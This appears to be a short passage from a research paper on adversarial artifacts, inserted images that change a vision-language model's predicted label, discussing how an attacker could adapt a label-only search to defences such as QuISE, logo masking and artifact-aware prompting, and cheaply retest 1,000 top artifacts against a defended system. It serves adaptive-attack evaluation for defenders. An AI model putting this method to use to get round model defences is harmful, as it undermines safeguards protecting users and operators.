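An artifact attacker could adapt to a defence using the existing search method. The search needs only predicted labels, so the attacker can run it on the model and its defence together to find artifacts that still change the label. Against *QuISE*, the search would tend to find wordless graphics. Against logo masking, it would tend to find items that the detector misses, and against artifact-aware prompting, items that the captioning model describes badly.

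The defence would make each query slower, since *QuISE* calls the model several times per picture. But the attacker wouldn't have to repeat the whole search. They could take the 1,000 best artifacts from an undefended model and retest them on the age task's thirty pictures, which would take 30,000 queries to the defended system. Defenders could run the same test and report the success rate of the artifacts that still work.
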